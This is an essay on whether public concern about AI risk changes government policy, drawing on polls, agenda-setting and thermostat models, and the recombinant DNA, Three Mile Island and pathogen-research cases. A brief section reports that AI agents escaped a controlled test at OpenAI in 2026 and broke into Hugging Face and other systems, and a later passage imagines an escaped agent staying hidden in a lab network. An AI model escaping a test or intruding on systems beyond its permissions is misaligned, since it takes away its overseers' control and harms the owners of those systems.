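In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. In May, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 percentage points. The letter and statement may have contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. Over those eight months, millions of people tried it, worried about their jobs, and read a great deal about AI that had nothing to do with extinction.

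In a July 2023 YouGov poll, three in four Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86% of voters thought it could accidentally cause a catastrophe, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors a cautious approach, released the poll. There is no matching poll from before the letters, so it can't show what they changed, but it does show that by that summer most people who could be persuaded that AI might threaten humanity already thought so.

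Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches instead. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May statement, but from a very low base, and barely changed around that November's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine and linked his death to an AI chatbot. Search counts are a crude measure, as the researchers acknowledge, and someone who is afraid of AI may well search for something else. The timing of the searches is more informative than the totals. News about Raine's death apparently led people to look up regulation, which warnings about human extinction had not done.

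### The intrusions and warnings of 2026

Loss of control over AI was mostly a prediction until 2026. In July of that year, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first. Reports of other unauthorized intrusions by agents followed, including one involving Australia's Medicare portal. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly quit because he feared AI might wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Major AI companies called for a slowdown in development, and 69% of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that they had followed this news, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

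Polls measured only small changes in concern over these months, when it should have risen a lot if expert warnings and real incidents raise it. In the same poll, which ended on September 20, 39% of adults said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the series began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, random variation alone could easily produce a three-point difference. August is also a poor baseline because the public already knew about Hugging Face by then. Only one question spans the whole period, whether AI could put humankind's future at risk, and people answered it roughly the same way in August 2025 and October 2026.

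Support for slowing AI development doesn't seem to have grown since 2023. In July 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow it down and 8% preferred to speed it up. In September 2026, 55% of adults said slowing it down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. The polls' wording and samples differ too much to conclude that support fell.

The incidents may have had more effect on which dangers people find believable. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the elimination of many jobs and 33% for human extinction. Jobs come first in most surveys, but this poll was taken just after AI agents had hacked computer systems. The poll has no earlier edition with the same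 list of risks, and respondents worried about "AI hacking" may have been picturing a criminal using a chatbot. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own, but even more worry about people using the models to harm others.

The 33% figure also suggests how much fear the humankind question could have missed. Nearly twice as many people agree that AI *could* threaten humanity's future as say there is a high risk of extinction.

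Party loyalty could also hide changes in public concern. President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax, and only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. If his words made some Republicans less afraid while the news made other people more afraid, overall concern could stay flat. Majorities in both parties worried about hacking, perhaps because it has already happened and is therefore harder to dismiss.

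Even a clear rise in concern in September would not have shown which event caused it. The resignation, the companies' warnings and the last weeks of an election campaign happened at nearly the same time, and CBS and Reuters/Ipsos interviewed people just after the first two. Separating their effects would have required a poll that asked new people the same questions every day from June onward.

### Was 2026 a "risk awareness moment"?

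Some people who work on AI governance use "risk awareness moment" to mean the point at which the people who matter for a decision are so concerned about extreme AI risks that extreme measures become possible. Such measures, like monitoring what every large computing cluster is running, are very burdensome or far outside what people currently consider thinkable. Even then, governments might act too slowly, decide that AI's benefits justify the risks, or fail to agree with each other.

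A risk awareness moment differs from a warning shot, which is an incident that does limited damage and alerts people to the risk of something worse. A warning shot can fail to change anyone's mind, and books, speeches and a steady run of unsettling research results can bring about a risk awareness moment without one. The audience also matters, because a safety agreement between companies might need only their leaders to be alarmed, while a national law needs many legislators to be.

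Most Americans were worried about AI in 2026, but most had already been worried in 2023. CBS found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

The shift toward accepting measures once considered extreme is clearer among company leaders than among officials. Some company leaders publicly asked for a slowdown in their own industry, which would have seemed very strange a few years earlier. In June, the administration forced two of Anthropic's models out of public access, an extreme measure by most standards. But this was before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the intrusion can't have made it possible. After the intrusions and the September warnings, Trump signed only a voluntary accord.

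The concept is also hard to test. An extreme government measure would imply that the moment had come, but without one, believers could still say that the measure had been possible but not inevitable. A better test would look for signs that exist before any decision, such as a large bloc of legislators sponsoring a mandatory halt to training, or voters who still support a halt after hearing what they would have to give up. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would make testing compulsory, which is a real constraint but well within what Washington was already willing to consider.

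## Does public attention usually change what governments regulate?

Policy usually tracks majority opinion more closely on issues that people pay attention to, although some researchers dispute this. Public attention leads to discussion of a problem more often than to regulation. Legislators can hold hearings for years without passing a law, and when they do pass one, they often rely on proposals that specialists wrote before most people had heard of the problem. Most of the evidence comes from government budgets and state laws on subjects like health care, so only some of it applies to AI laboratories.

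### How a problem gets attention and loses it

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and politics develop in three more or less independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think government should fix. The policy stream consists of ideas that specialists draft and refine, often long before any politician wants them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration and the national mood. A big change becomes possible when the three streams come together, usually for a short time, and an advocate with a ready proposal connects it to the problem. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window.

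If Kingdon is right, public concern about AI risk can give Congress a problem to address and some pressure to act, but not a policy. Suppose AI agents shut down a hospital network and Congress wants to respond within weeks. If the only finished bill in the committee's files is about labeling chatbots, Congress may well pass it, and the people who wanted inspections of training runs will have to wait for another opportunity. The media came up as important in about a quarter of Kingdon's interviews, compared with more than four-fifths for interest groups. But his interviewees were insiders, who may underestimate how much outsiders influence them.

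In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy on an issue can barely move for decades and then change drastically. They argued that legislators can deal with only a few issues at once and leave the rest to small communities of agencies, committees and companies. Such a community keeps control for as long as outsiders accept its view of the issue, for example that nuclear power means cheap, clean electricity. When critics change that view, other committees, courts and state governments get involved, which attracts more attention and more participants. The original community can then lose control within a few years. Budgets show a similar pattern. Spending on a given program hardly changes in most years, but enormous changes happen far more often than a bell curve would predict.

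On this view, a campaign can look like a failure until it succeeds. This belief is convenient for campaigners because it excuses any amount of failure, and nobody can use the theory to predict which quiet years will end in a collapse.

Attention to a problem often arrives with a focusing event, which is sudden, widely noticed and may open the way to new policy. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events had more effect where an organized group was ready to use them. Earthquake scientists and engineers pushed for research and preparation after each big earthquake, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes. Sometimes an event ends a long deadlock. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law that its members had argued about for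 more than a decade.

Public attention rarely lasts. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" that begins when experts are worried about a problem and the public is not. Then something alarms the public, and people are confident that the problem can be solved. They gradually realize what solving it would cost, lose interest, and turn to another issue. Afterwards the problem gets only occasional attention. However, Downs thought that agencies and programs created during the alarm often survive after the public loses interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency, created in 1970, still exists, although in many years since then almost nobody has told Gallup that pollution was the country's most important problem.

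For AI, this would make the period of alarm useful mainly as a chance to establish lasting oversight. Public concern about AI may already be late in the cycle, since most Americans want to stay ahead of China, which suggests they have noticed at least one drawback of slowing down.

### The thermostat

These accounts help explain when policy might change, but they don't predict by how much. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, use a model that does. They compare the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room is warm enough. In symbols,

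R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the level it currently has, and R is its demand for more. Pollsters rarely measure P*, because hardly anyone could say how many billions the government should spend on defense. They ask whether the government should do more or less, which measures R. The two-thirds of Americans who told Navigator Research that they want more regulation of AI were expressing a positive R. They could have meant a little more or a great deal more.

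Policy then changes in proportion to R. The full equation also covers other influences, such as which party governs, and Soroka and Wlezien show how to add salience as a multiplier between 0 and 1. Without the other influences, it becomes

change in P = k × S × R

where S is salience and k is how strongly the government responds when salience is at its maximum.

The following example uses invented numbers. Oversight of AI research runs from 0, where the government knows nothing, to 100, where it approves every step of training. k is 0.5, and each row covers one year.

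| Situation | Preferred level, P* | Current level as people see it, P | Demand, R | Salience, S | Rise in oversight over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried public, low salience | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.1 | 2 |
| More worry, same salience | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Original worry, high salience | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.8 | 16 |
| High salience after a weak accord | 60 | 45 | 15 | 0.8 | 6 |

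Making people want much stricter oversight adds only one point a year when salience is low, while making them care more about the oversight they already want adds 14. Since most Americans already say they want AI regulated, campaigners should probably spend less effort persuading people that AI is dangerous and more on making AI regulation matter to their votes. But salience multiplies R whatever its sign, so if most people came to think the government regulated AI too much, making R negative, higher salience would speed up deregulation.

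The last row shows the possible effect of a weak but visible measure, such as a voluntary accord that the government announces in response to pressure. In this example, the accord raises oversight only from 20 to 22, but it gets so much coverage that people think the level is now 45. Demand falls from 40 to 15, and oversight rises by 6 points in the following year. If people had judged the accord accurately, demand would have been 38 and the rise would have been about 15. The accord therefore added 2 points of oversight at first but made the next year's rise about 9 points smaller.

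If the public had been paying little attention, the same accord would have been worthwhile. The government would hardly have been responding to public demand anyway, so losing some of that demand would have reduced oversight by only about 1 point. A weak measure reduces later oversight most when the public is paying attention, which is also when politicians have the most reason to announce one.

Trump's voluntary accord with the technology chiefs in September 2026 doesn't seem to have satisfied many people. In an Ipsos poll just afterwards, most voters said his administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. But there was no comparable poll from just before the accord, so public demand for government action may still have fallen a little.

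### Does the thermostat work on real policy?

Budget data provide good support for the part of the model in which policy affects demand. Soroka and Wlezien used surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. Net support for more spending was the share of people who said "too little" minus the share who said "too much." In American data from 1976 to 2002, net support fell as spending rose in all six areas they tested: defense, welfare, health, education, the environment and big cities. For example, a 3.3% increase in defense spending lowered net support by 2.1 points.

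The estimates for each area rest on only 26 yearly observations and depend on how one measures policy. Each point of net support for defense corresponded to a wish for another $4.7 billion when Soroka and Wlezien used actual spending, but only $2.5 billion when they used congressional appropriations. They also admit that politicians and the public could both have responded to the same outside event. The same problem applies to Mythos and the June order.

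The thermostatic response also depends on people noticing what the government does. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), an interview with Soroka and Wlezien, describes evidence that newspapers and television give a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that the public as a whole reacts to it, including people who don't follow politics closely. Soroka (2017) adds that this information must be clear and accurate. Federal systems make it less clear because several governments make policy on the same subject. An American who reads that California has passed an AI law and that the federal government wants to block such laws would struggle to tell whether regulation has increased overall.

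Salience also affects this part of the model. *The Responsive Public* (Franklin and Wlezien, 1997) used more than two decades of European surveys to study how an issue's salience changes the public's reaction to policy. If few people care about an issue, a new law may barely reduce demand because hardly anyone hears of it. The accord in the example would then reduce demand by even less than 1 point.

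The thermostatic model may not apply to some issues. According to *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, it describes issues on which people expect different policies from different parties. On nonpartisan issues, people don't expect policy to change when a new party takes power, so their demand for policy doesn't shift in response. AI is somewhere in between, because majorities of both parties support regulation but disagree about slowing development. If AI becomes a normal partisan issue, a future Democratic president might reduce demand for AI rules just by taking office.

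### How often do majorities get what they want?

In a 2003 review of 30 published studies, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases tested, and that the effect was substantial in at least a third. The effect was stronger on issues that were more salient to the public. Opinion still mattered when researchers took interest groups, parties and elites into account, and governments had not become noticeably more or less responsive over time.

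Burstein doubted how far these results applied to other issues, because researchers had mostly studied prominent ones. In a later book, Burstein argued for starting with a representative sample of policies, prominent or not. Suppose Congress considers 100 issues and pollsters ask about the ten most prominent. If policy matches public opinion on seven of those ten, a researcher who starts from the polls will report a match rate of 70%, even though the public may have had no influence on the other 90 issues, and perhaps no opinion about them.

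*Democracy's Denominator*, by Jason Barabas (2016), addressed this problem by starting from the policy agenda itself, covering hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000. It reports little or no relationship between public opinion and policy outcomes overall, and a negative one on highly salient issues that attracted media attention. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Barabas for the claim that elites and institutions decide issues when public salience is low. That may be true, but his results count against their broader argument, because they don't suggest that raising salience gives the public more control.

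The negative relationship could arise without politicians deliberately defying the public. Issues that Congress settles quickly may drop out of the news before they become very salient, while a popular proposal that one party blocks can stay in the news for years. High salience would then be partly a sign of deadlock. If this is right, Barabas's result is weaker evidence about what happens when a campaign makes an issue more salient than about which issues become salient in the first place.

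American states offer a better comparison because all 50 make policy on many of the same subjects. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Lax and Phillips estimated public opinion in every state on 39 policies in areas including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. State policy was highly responsive to opinion on the specific policy, but it matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

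These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose 55%, 65% and 75% of people in three states support a law, and only the third state passes it. Policy is responsive to opinion, because the state with the most support acted, but the majorities in the other two states didn't get what they wanted. Similarly, a campaign could make an AI law more likely in every state and still lose in most of them.

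Policy seems more likely to match public opinion when an issue is salient. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up, describes this as a key implication of Lax and Phillips's work. It examined seven salient policies on health care and immigration and found that the gap between policy and majority opinion had narrowed somewhat but persisted. States were more likely to bring policy into line with opinion when the majority was lopsided. That is encouraging for people who want AI regulated, although the large majorities for stricter regulation in general may not extend to any particular rule on frontier research.

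The improvement may also be small. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka calculated that the 50 states chose the majority's preferred policy 59% of the time on ten high-profile issues, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. This figure can't be compared directly with Lax and Phillips's because the two studies covered different issues, but it casts doubt on the idea that majorities nearly always win on prominent issues.

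Individual legislators do a little better at following majority opinion. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a vote on whether to keep or repeal a law. In a draft study, Matsusaka (2024) compared the results of such votes on 32 laws in nine states with 4,094 votes legislators had cast on the same laws. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. The study avoids most of the problems of polls because it measures opinion by how people actually voted after a campaign. However, it includes only laws that someone disliked enough to collect signatures against, and legislators may be more careful, or more partisan, on those.

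The published version, by Matsusaka (2025), contrasts legislators' votes with earlier estimates that specific policies match majority opinion about half the time. Part of the difference may arise because a bill that most voters and legislators support can still die if a committee chair won't schedule it, the other chamber ignores it, or the governor vetoes it. A campaign that raises public attention equally everywhere could therefore do less for a bill than one that persuades a single committee chair.

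Climate policy is a closer comparison with AI than most, because it also involves long-term risks, technical arguments and wealthy companies. In *The importance of salience*, Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018) found that American states were more likely to adopt climate policies when environmental issues were more salient to the public. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that campaigns to raise salience are effective, but that overstates the finding, because the study didn't examine campaigns. States where people care a lot about climate change also tend to have more Democratic legislators and stronger environmental groups. Researchers can adjust for such differences, but they can't randomly assign levels of public concern to states, so it is hard to isolate the effect of salience.

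Trippenbach and colleagues also mention research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with measurable policy outcomes since 1945. This is good evidence that organized groups matter, but a group can change a bill without the public hearing about it, for example by sending a lawyer to meet committee staff.

Overall, the evidence suggests that public attention makes a popular policy more likely to become law, but probably doesn't raise its chances enough to make a very unlikely law likely.

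### When the rich or the companies disagree

Majorities may also appear more powerful than they are because they often want the same things as richer people. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that American pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They compared the preferences of people with median incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organized interest groups. The preferences of people with median incomes predicted policy when considered alone, but their effect fell to almost zero once Gilens and Page accounted for the other two groups. The government adopted about 45% of proposals that four in five affluent people supported, but about 18% of those that only one in five supported.

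Other researchers soon found reasons to doubt that this proved America is an oligarchy, as newspapers had reported. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir argued that the opinions of average and affluent citizens are so closely correlated that Gilens and Page's method could easily miss the influence of average citizens. Peter Enns pointed out that if both groups usually want the same thing, the middle class will usually get what it wants even if politicians only listen to the rich.

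Gilens defended the original result, arguing that counting majorities hides differences in how strongly each group supports a proposal, and that the affluent had much more influence when the gap in support was large. He has a point, but 53% to 47% is still a surprisingly narrow margin for a group said to control the government. The affluent people in this study were also not very elite. The 90th percentile was a household income of about $146,000 in 2012, which is closer to what a well-paid professional earns than to what the head of an AI company does.

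AI might be one of the issues on which income groups disagree. A June 2025 survey by Trippenbach and colleagues of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, found that better-off people were more optimistic about AI, while people with lower incomes were substantially more concerned about its negative effects. If Gilens and Page are right, widespread worry among poorer voters will influence AI policy less than one would expect from the polls. But a difference in optimism doesn't mean that most affluent people oppose regulation, so AI could still be among the 90% of issues on which both groups want the same thing.

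Companies often have the greatest advantage when the public is paying little attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Hardly any voters cared about the subject, so politicians had little reason to learn about it. They deferred to the managers' expertise and often let working groups full of business representatives write the rules. Executive pay made voters angry, and on that issue managers lost much of their usual advantage.

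In Culpepper's account, public attention is useful even if it doesn't let voters choose the policy. An angry public gives a politician a reason to hire an expert who doesn't work for the industry, or to reject a draft that the industry wrote. This account doesn't fit easily with Barabas's finding that policy follows opinion least on the most prominent issues. Perhaps companies lose influence and political parties gain it when an issue becomes prominent, but the parties then deadlock.

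Companies can also regain their advantage. Suppose Congress passes a popular law that requires AI developers to test their models "adequately" before training larger ones. Deciding which tests count as adequate might take two years of technical meetings that few reporters would attend. By then, if Downs is right, most voters would have lost interest, but the companies would still be sending engineers to every meeting. AI firms also spend heavily on elections and lobbying, which may help them resist public pressure while the issue is prominent.

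### Which findings apply to AI research?

Culpepper's account probably applies best to frontier AI. Takeover law is dull and technical, but an outsider can read it. To judge whether a training run is dangerous, a legislator needs information that only the developer has and help from specialists, many of whom work for the companies she wants to regulate. This makes deferring to those companies even more tempting. The main complication is that AI companies don't all want the same thing, as OpenAI's call for compulsory testing showed.

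Oversight of frontier AI also depends less on public attention because so few companies are involved. A government that wanted to inspect every restaurant would need a law, thousands of inspectors and public support for their salaries, but officials can learn about most frontier AI research in the United States by reaching fewer than a dozen companies. The testing agreements between CAISI and five developers didn't require a new law or much public interest. Studies of how voters influence legislatures therefore miss direct pressure on executives by a few alarmed officials, which may be unusually important for AI.

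The thermostat model applies better to AI products than to AI research. Parents can see whether a chatbot still talks to their children about suicide after a new law takes effect, but they mostly have to guess whether anyone inspects training runs. People who don't realize that CAISI's tests are voluntary may demand less oversight than they would otherwise. And if the National Security Agency secretly began inspecting every large training run, people would go on demanding oversight as if nothing had changed.

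Secrecy also affects which accidents become focusing events. Birkland's definition requires the public and policymakers to learn about an event at almost the same time. The intrusion into Hugging Face met this condition fairly well because it damaged another company's systems and became public. If an AI agent had escaped the same test but stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company might have fixed the problem without telling anyone. The public would mostly hear about accidents that spread outside laboratories, even if near misses inside laboratories were more common and just as informative.

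A reporting law could change this, but its effect would depend on who reads the reports. If developers had to report serious accidents only to a security agency, officials might become alarmed while the public stayed calm. Publishing the reports would let voters, journalists and rival companies react too, but it could also give developers a reason to search less carefully for accidents or to describe them in language that attracts little attention.

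The state studies are the hardest to apply to frontier AI research. Lax and Phillips could compare 50 state governments because every state has schools, hospitals and police. Similar comparisons should eventually work for children's use of chatbots, which happens in every state, and for data centers, which many states have. Frontier research takes place in far fewer states. If California passes a strict law on it and Nebraska doesn't, the explanation might be that Californians worry more, or that Nebraska has no frontier laboratory to regulate.

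## What happened to other risky research once the public was alarmed?

Studies of budgets and state laws reveal little about laboratories, but American governments have tightened oversight of risky science in response to alarm before. They did so over genetic engineering in the 1970s, after a reactor accident in 1979, and over experiments on dangerous viruses since 2011. The new federal rules bound every company doing the work only in the reactor case, mainly because an agency already had the power to license reactors.

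### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into viruses or bacteria. They often used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so some of them worried that an altered strain could infect people and start an epidemic. At a conference in 1973, they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) recounts that the academy's panel recommended that scientists postpone certain experiments, that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) draw up guidelines, and that experts hold an international conference. The moratorium, which began in 1974, was voluntary.

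In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to discuss recombinant DNA research, and agreed that the precautions for an experiment should match its estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of this research, issued guidelines on June 23, 1976. Experiments with organisms that scientists considered harmless needed only a basic laboratory, while those with infectious pathogens needed airlocks and protective clothing, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

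The guidelines governed the research itself, years before most companies had anything to sell, but they bound only laboratories that NIH funded. Scientists who broke them risked losing their grants, and other federal agencies soon set the same condition for the researchers they supported. A company spending its own money could ignore them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that critics had objected to this gap before NIH published the guidelines. In 1978, The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that private industry still faced no imposed restrictions.

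Most companies complied with the guidelines anyway. The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies forced them to, but Johnson, writing for Congress's research service at the time, describes their compliance as voluntary. Johnson's account is more plausible. In 1980 a senator introduced a bill that would have required laboratories outside the guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering work, and Congress would have had little need for it if agencies already controlled those laboratories. Congress took no action on the bill.

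Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got rules for recombinant DNA research that applied regardless of who funded it. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for this research at the second-highest level of containment, and several of its biologists objected. In June 1976 a Boston newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and a secretary brought the story to Mayor Alfred Vellucci, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). Many of his voters lived near factories and had long complained that nobody considered their health when choosing the sites.

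The city council held its first hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines, and after a second hearing it imposed a moratorium. Scheffler says the moratorium lasted three months, while *A Controversy On Tape* says six. Time's *Doomsday* reported that work did not resume until February 1977, when the council passed an ordinance slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines. By then, a review board of local citizens, including clerical workers and physicians, had spent months questioning experts.

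Cambridge based its rules on its ordinary power to protect public health, so they applied to private companies too. In 1982, the biotechnology firm Biogen had to negotiate with the city because it wanted to grow altered bacteria at 100 times the scale local rules allowed. By 2024, about ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

Cambridge is fairly good evidence that public alarm can change oversight of research. Federal officials had already settled on their guidelines, and the city went further after a newspaper story and two public hearings. However, Vellucci was used to fighting Harvard (he had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard because of a parking problem), and the biologists who opposed the laboratory gave him a credible reason to do it again. If biologists had all agreed that the laboratory was safe, the newspaper might have had no story.

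Congress came close to passing a national law and then gave up. Its members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, with proposals ranging from licensing laboratories to banning the research until someone had assessed its risks. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that some kind of federal law would eventually control the research. Four committees held extensive hearings, and one major bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

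One reason was that some of the scientists who first raised the alarm had changed their minds. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reported that they now thought the research could be completely safe and were trying to get rid of the strictest provisions, especially those in Senator Edward Kennedy's bill. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether to trust scientists to regulate themselves and whether to leave the matter to local governments. The guidelines may also have weakened the case for a law, like the voluntary accord in the thermostat example, because members could tell worried voters that NIH was already dealing with the problem.

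NIH kept the guidelines after the alarm faded, but loosened them as the experiments continued without causing harm. In 1981 it exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, a strain that about 80% of studies used. Two biologists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH when it issued the guidelines, had preferred them to a law partly because they would be easier to revise.

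NIH's rules are still in force after nearly 50 years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards. The new policy would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports, according to an NIH comparison (2026).

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators didn't realize the reactor was losing cooling water, and they made the problem worse by cutting back the emergency supply. The reactor core partly melted. The 2 million people in the area received, on average, about one-sixth of the radiation dose from a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses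 and inspects reactors.

Biologists had argued about recombinant DNA for years before most people heard of it, but the public and officials learned of the accident at Three Mile Island at almost the same time. President Carter appointed a commission, which reported in October 1979. It recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, and called for accredited training institutions for operators. A separate inquiry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reached many of the same conclusions.

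The NRC then became much stricter. It required plants to report significant events immediately and staffed an operations center around the clock to receive them. It put its enforcement staff in a separate office and began publishing regular assessments of how well companies ran their plants. It also expanded its resident inspector program, so that at least two inspectors now live near each plant and work there full time. The program was first authorized in 1977, before the accident, so the accident led only to its expansion.

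Within nine months, the industry had also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its members had a selfish reason to check on each other, since another accident at any plant would have damaged them all. A private inspectorate is limited because it depends on the companies it inspects, but this one supplemented a regulator that kept its own inspectors and could take away a company's license.

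These changes applied to plants that were already selling electricity, so they are weak evidence about oversight of research. But they show that alarm can produce lasting oversight, because the inspectors are still at the plants more than 45 years later. *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, calls it the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear power regulation.

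It is hard to establish how much public fear contributed to these reforms. The accident exposed faulty equipment and poor training, which a competent regulator would have wanted to fix even if nobody outside the industry had noticed. The NRC mentions the growth of public fear and distrust but does not claim that this caused the reforms. Public attention probably sped them up and made them harder for companies to resist.

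### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Supporters thought such experiments would help scientists recognize a coming pandemic, while critics thought the experiments could start one. A federal advisory board asked journals to withhold details that might help someone repeat the work. It reversed its position a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily paused these experiments for about a year.

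In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a system for reviewing risky proposals individually before funding them. Until then, most of the alarm had come from scientists and security officials.

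Covid-19 left millions of people with an opinion about whether the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. President Trump's order of May 5, 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, blamed the Biden administration for weak oversight of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen more dangerous properties. Two days later, NIH announced that it would not accept new applications to fund such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

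A permanent policy took more than a year. In July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It prohibits federal funding for research that makes a pathogen, for example, spread more easily or resist a vaccine, if the research could have serious consequences for society. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who campaigns against such work, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the policy covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that research NIH flagged and suspended in 2025 stays suspended until agencies finish their detailed guidance.

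Scientists doing funded research must declare in writing whether a proposed experiment might fall into the prohibited category, and an independent board reviews the doubtful ones. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that an experiment is not risky. A scientist whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a violation.

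The government has less oversight of privately funded research. Suppose three laboratories plan the same experiment to make an ordinary flu virus more contagious. The first is at a university and wants a federal grant, the second is at the same university but has foundation money, and the third belongs to a start-up with only private funding. The government will refuse to fund the first experiment. It should learn about the second from the university's annual report, because institutions that receive federal life-science money must disclose this kind of work regardless of who funds it. It may never learn about the third, because the U.S. Government policy only "strongly encourages" companies without federal funding to set up similar oversight.

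The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new law. The 2025 order had set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. More than a year later, officials were still planning for a working group to explore the options.

Congress can regulate private laboratories. Laboratories that hold certain pathogens must follow registration and inspection rules regardless of who funds them, and Congress greatly strengthened those rules in 2002, after anthrax letters killed five people. By contrast, arguments about what an experiment might do have mostly led to conditions on funding.

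Those conditions have also been less stable than the recombinant DNA guidelines. The July 2026 policy is the fifth federal policy on dangerous biological research since 2012. Presidents and agencies made these policies without a new law, so a later administration can replace this one too.

### What the three cases have in common

| Question | Recombinant DNA | Three Mile Island | Dangerous pathogens |
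|---|---|---|---|
| Who was alarmed? | Biologists from 1973, then Cambridge residents and members of Congress | The public and officials at almost the same time | Scientists and security officials from 2011, then much of the public after Covid-19 |
| What did the government do? | NIH set conditions on grants, and some cities passed ordinances | The NRC added inspectors, reporting duties and enforcement | The White House paused some funding, introduced reviews, then banned funding |
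| Did it reach the research itself? | Yes, in funded laboratories and in cities with their own rules | No, it covered commercial power plants | Yes, but mainly in institutions with federal funding |
| How long did it last? | Nearly 50 years so far, with looser rules after 1978 | More than 45 years so far | About three years for the pause, with repeated changes of policy since |

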